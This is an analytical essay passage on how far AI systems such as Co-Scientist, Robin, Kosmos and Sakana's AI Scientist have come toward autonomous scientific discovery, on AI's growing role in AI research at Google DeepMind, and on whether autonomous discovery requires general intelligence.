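In Google's Co-Scientist, some agents propose hypotheses and others criticise them. The system then compares the hypotheses in pairs, gives them chess-style ratings based on the results, and rewrites the best ones. In its most famous trial, it took two days to suggest how certain genetic elements spread between species of bacteria. A group at Imperial College London had spent years establishing the mechanism but had not yet published it. However, the system had a 2023 paper in which the group had published an important clue, which makes the result less surprising.

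Robin, an AI system from the non-profit FutureHouse, came closer to a full research cycle. It suggested treating dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, by helping cells behind the retina clear away debris. People tested its first suggestions, and Robin analysed the results and then proposed ripasudil, a drug already used for glaucoma in Japan. The evidence comes from cells in a dish, and nobody has shown that ripasudil helps patients with this disease.

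The accuracy figures in *Kosmos* (2025) are especially informative because outside experts checked individual statements. They checked statements about data by repeating the analysis independently, and statements about the literature by looking for published support. About 86% of the data statements and 82% of the literature statements held up, but only 58% of those that combined evidence into an interpretation did. Interpretation is the part closest to what Deutsch means by explanation.

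The first AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI, could produce a paper on machine learning for about $15. When Joeran Beel and colleagues tested it in early 2025, five of its 12 experiments failed because of coding errors, and it described well-known techniques as new. *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (2026) reports that the second version produced a manuscript that passed peer review at a workshop of a major conference. That was a step forward, but workshops accept most of what they receive, and Sakana had chosen its three submissions from a larger set of papers.

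Google's extended version of Co-Scientist, from August 2026, also plans experiments, operates laboratory equipment and writes papers. According to TechFeed's summary of its tests, the system worked entirely by itself in computer science, jointly with people in biology, and under human leadership in materials science. One materials project looked for a safer way to make a layered material that normally requires a toxic etching step. After 25 rounds of human feedback, the system produced a layered structure close to the target, though nobody had yet confirmed how its atoms were arranged.

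*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, a roadmap published in July 2026, found no verified case of an agent making a novel discovery and confirming it experimentally without people. The systems that reasoned most independently needed people to run the experiments, and those that completed the whole cycle alone did so only on computers. Scientists had also disputed the novelty of what the most autonomous chemistry systems had made. For example, the developers of A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported in 2023 that it had made 41 new inorganic materials, but other chemists concluded from the same data that it had made none.

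The roadmap's conclusion seems to conflict with King's about Adam. Both are defensible, because Adam's discoveries were small, people repeated the crucial experiments, and the roadmap is about much broader systems. *End-to-end autonomous scientific discovery on a real optical platform* (2026) had also appeared in April, so people evidently disagree about what "end-to-end" or "novel" should mean.

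Requiring a system to do its own lab work sets a standard that would be unfair to people. Many professors leave lab work to technicians and still get credit for the discoveries. A system that designs the right experiment and asks a person to run it has done the scientific thinking. It matters more that people chose the disease, dataset or material, and often the best of several outputs, because those choices can account for much of the discovery.

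### AI research by AI

AI research should be the easiest science to automate, because most of its experiments are programs and the companies that build the agents know the subject well. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes two views of the extent to which AI companies now use AI in their own research. Some observers see it as a sign that full automation is coming and may speed up progress dramatically. Others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

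Google's figures partly support both sides. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although AI was automating parts of it. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI wrote more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code. The share of code changes in which AI did about three quarters or more of the work rose from 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

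The 88% means that someone had to be there, not that people did 88% of the work, since guidance may be a sentence or two. Speeding up one part of a job also helps less than one might expect. In 2025 AlphaEvolve sped up a key routine in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by only 1%. A routine that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19% less time, so this one must have accounted for only about a twentieth of the total. Writing code is a much larger share of AI research than that, but researchers also have to wait for training runs and decide what the results mean.

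In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's progress. He added that full self-improvement was still far away. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*, reports that agents now control some of the laboratory's computing budget and decide which experiments to run for the next Gemini model. Kavukcuoglu's remarks are hard to reconcile with the October report's finding that the overall pace had stayed about the same. They could both be right if the research is getting harder at the same time, or if the help arrived mostly after the report's measurements. The company hasn't said how much of the budget the agents control, so the October report is the better evidence for now.

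If agents learn to run AI research by themselves, it would be quite plausible that automating this one science is equivalent to building general intelligence. A system that did only AI research would still be narrow, but its owner could tell it to build a general intelligence. The same is true of Drexler's services, because the ones that develop new services are doing AI research.

### How science differs from the tasks that fell

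Unlike a benchmark, science has no fixed set of questions, so researchers have to choose which ones to pursue. A 2024 study gives some direct evidence of how well models do this. Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford had more than 100 researchers write or review ideas for projects on language models. Reviewers who didn't know the source rated a model's ideas as more novel than the researchers' ideas. The team then had 43 researchers carry out randomly selected ideas, spending over 100 hours on each. Once reviewers could see the finished projects, their ratings of the model's ideas fell much further than their ratings of the human ones, and the model's advantage disappeared. The model is now two years old, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with the models that proved the autumn's theorems.

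Checking a hypothesis in the laboratory is also slower than checking a proof. Suppose one in 50 of a model's hypotheses is true, and the model's own screening keeps 90% of the true ones and drops 90% of the false ones. Of 1,000 hypotheses, it keeps 18 true ones and 98 false ones. A laboratory that needs a month for each test would spend almost ten years on those 116, while Lean could check 116 ordinary proofs very quickly. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validation the new bottleneck in science and treats it as the most urgent question for research funders.

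Slow experiments delay discoveries for every researcher and make models harder to train. This supports a claim about when autonomous discovery will arrive, but it has no direct bearing on whether the work requires general intelligence. It matters indirectly because a researcher who can run only a few experiments has to choose them well, and a good choice may draw on knowledge from any field. Robotic laboratories and better simulations would make choosing well less important.

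Deutsch's best examples come from the changing aims of science. In 1964 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson were trying to get rid of a faint hiss in a radio antenna. They checked the equipment and cleaned out pigeon droppings, but the hiss remained. It turned out to be radiation left over from the early universe, and they won a Nobel Prize for finding it. A system trained only to reduce noise would have counted the remaining hiss as a failure or learned to subtract it.

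A general model is not limited in this way, because it can read about cosmology and suggest that the noise is the interesting part. Penzias and Wilson themselves learned what they had found from physicists at Princeton who were already looking for it. It is less clear whether a model would drop its assigned task at the right moment. Developers mostly train models to do what people ask, and Wolf is right that this prepares them poorly for setting the question aside, but developers could change that training.

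### Who poses the problem

Making a discovery within a problem that has already been posed does not always require general intelligence, as the robot scientist Adam and the discovery of halicin show. Some particular problems may still require it. For instance, no narrow system has produced anything close to the proofs of autumn 2026.

The claim that autonomous discovery requires general intelligence has better support for a whole research programme than the old claims about chess or Go had. If the programme may lead anywhere, whoever runs it has to handle unfamiliar tasks of almost any kind, which is nearly the definition of general intelligence. The claim is then true but uninteresting, for the same reason that an unrestricted Turing test is AI-complete. The answer is less obvious when the programme has limits, such as ten years of work on yeast genes. Surprises could still come from outside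 those limits, such as a contaminated sample or an effect that only a physicist would recognise. But most weeks in a laboratory bring no such surprises, and a narrow system that asked a person for help with the odd cases might do nearly all the work. Such a system would not be fully autonomous, which Aguirre would consider an advantage.

Neither narrow systems nor general models have run such a research programme, so their failure is little evidence about whether it requires general intelligence. A fair test would give a system and several human groups the same field, budget and equipment for several years, and let each choose its own questions. Experts would then judge the results without knowing who had produced them. The human groups are essential for comparison, because many research programmes run by people also fail.

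A test of whether autonomous scientific discovery requires general intelligence would have to include at least one narrow system among the competitors. Finding one could be hard because, according to Faisal, even Google DeepMind, which made AlphaFold, now uses one general approach for both science and products.
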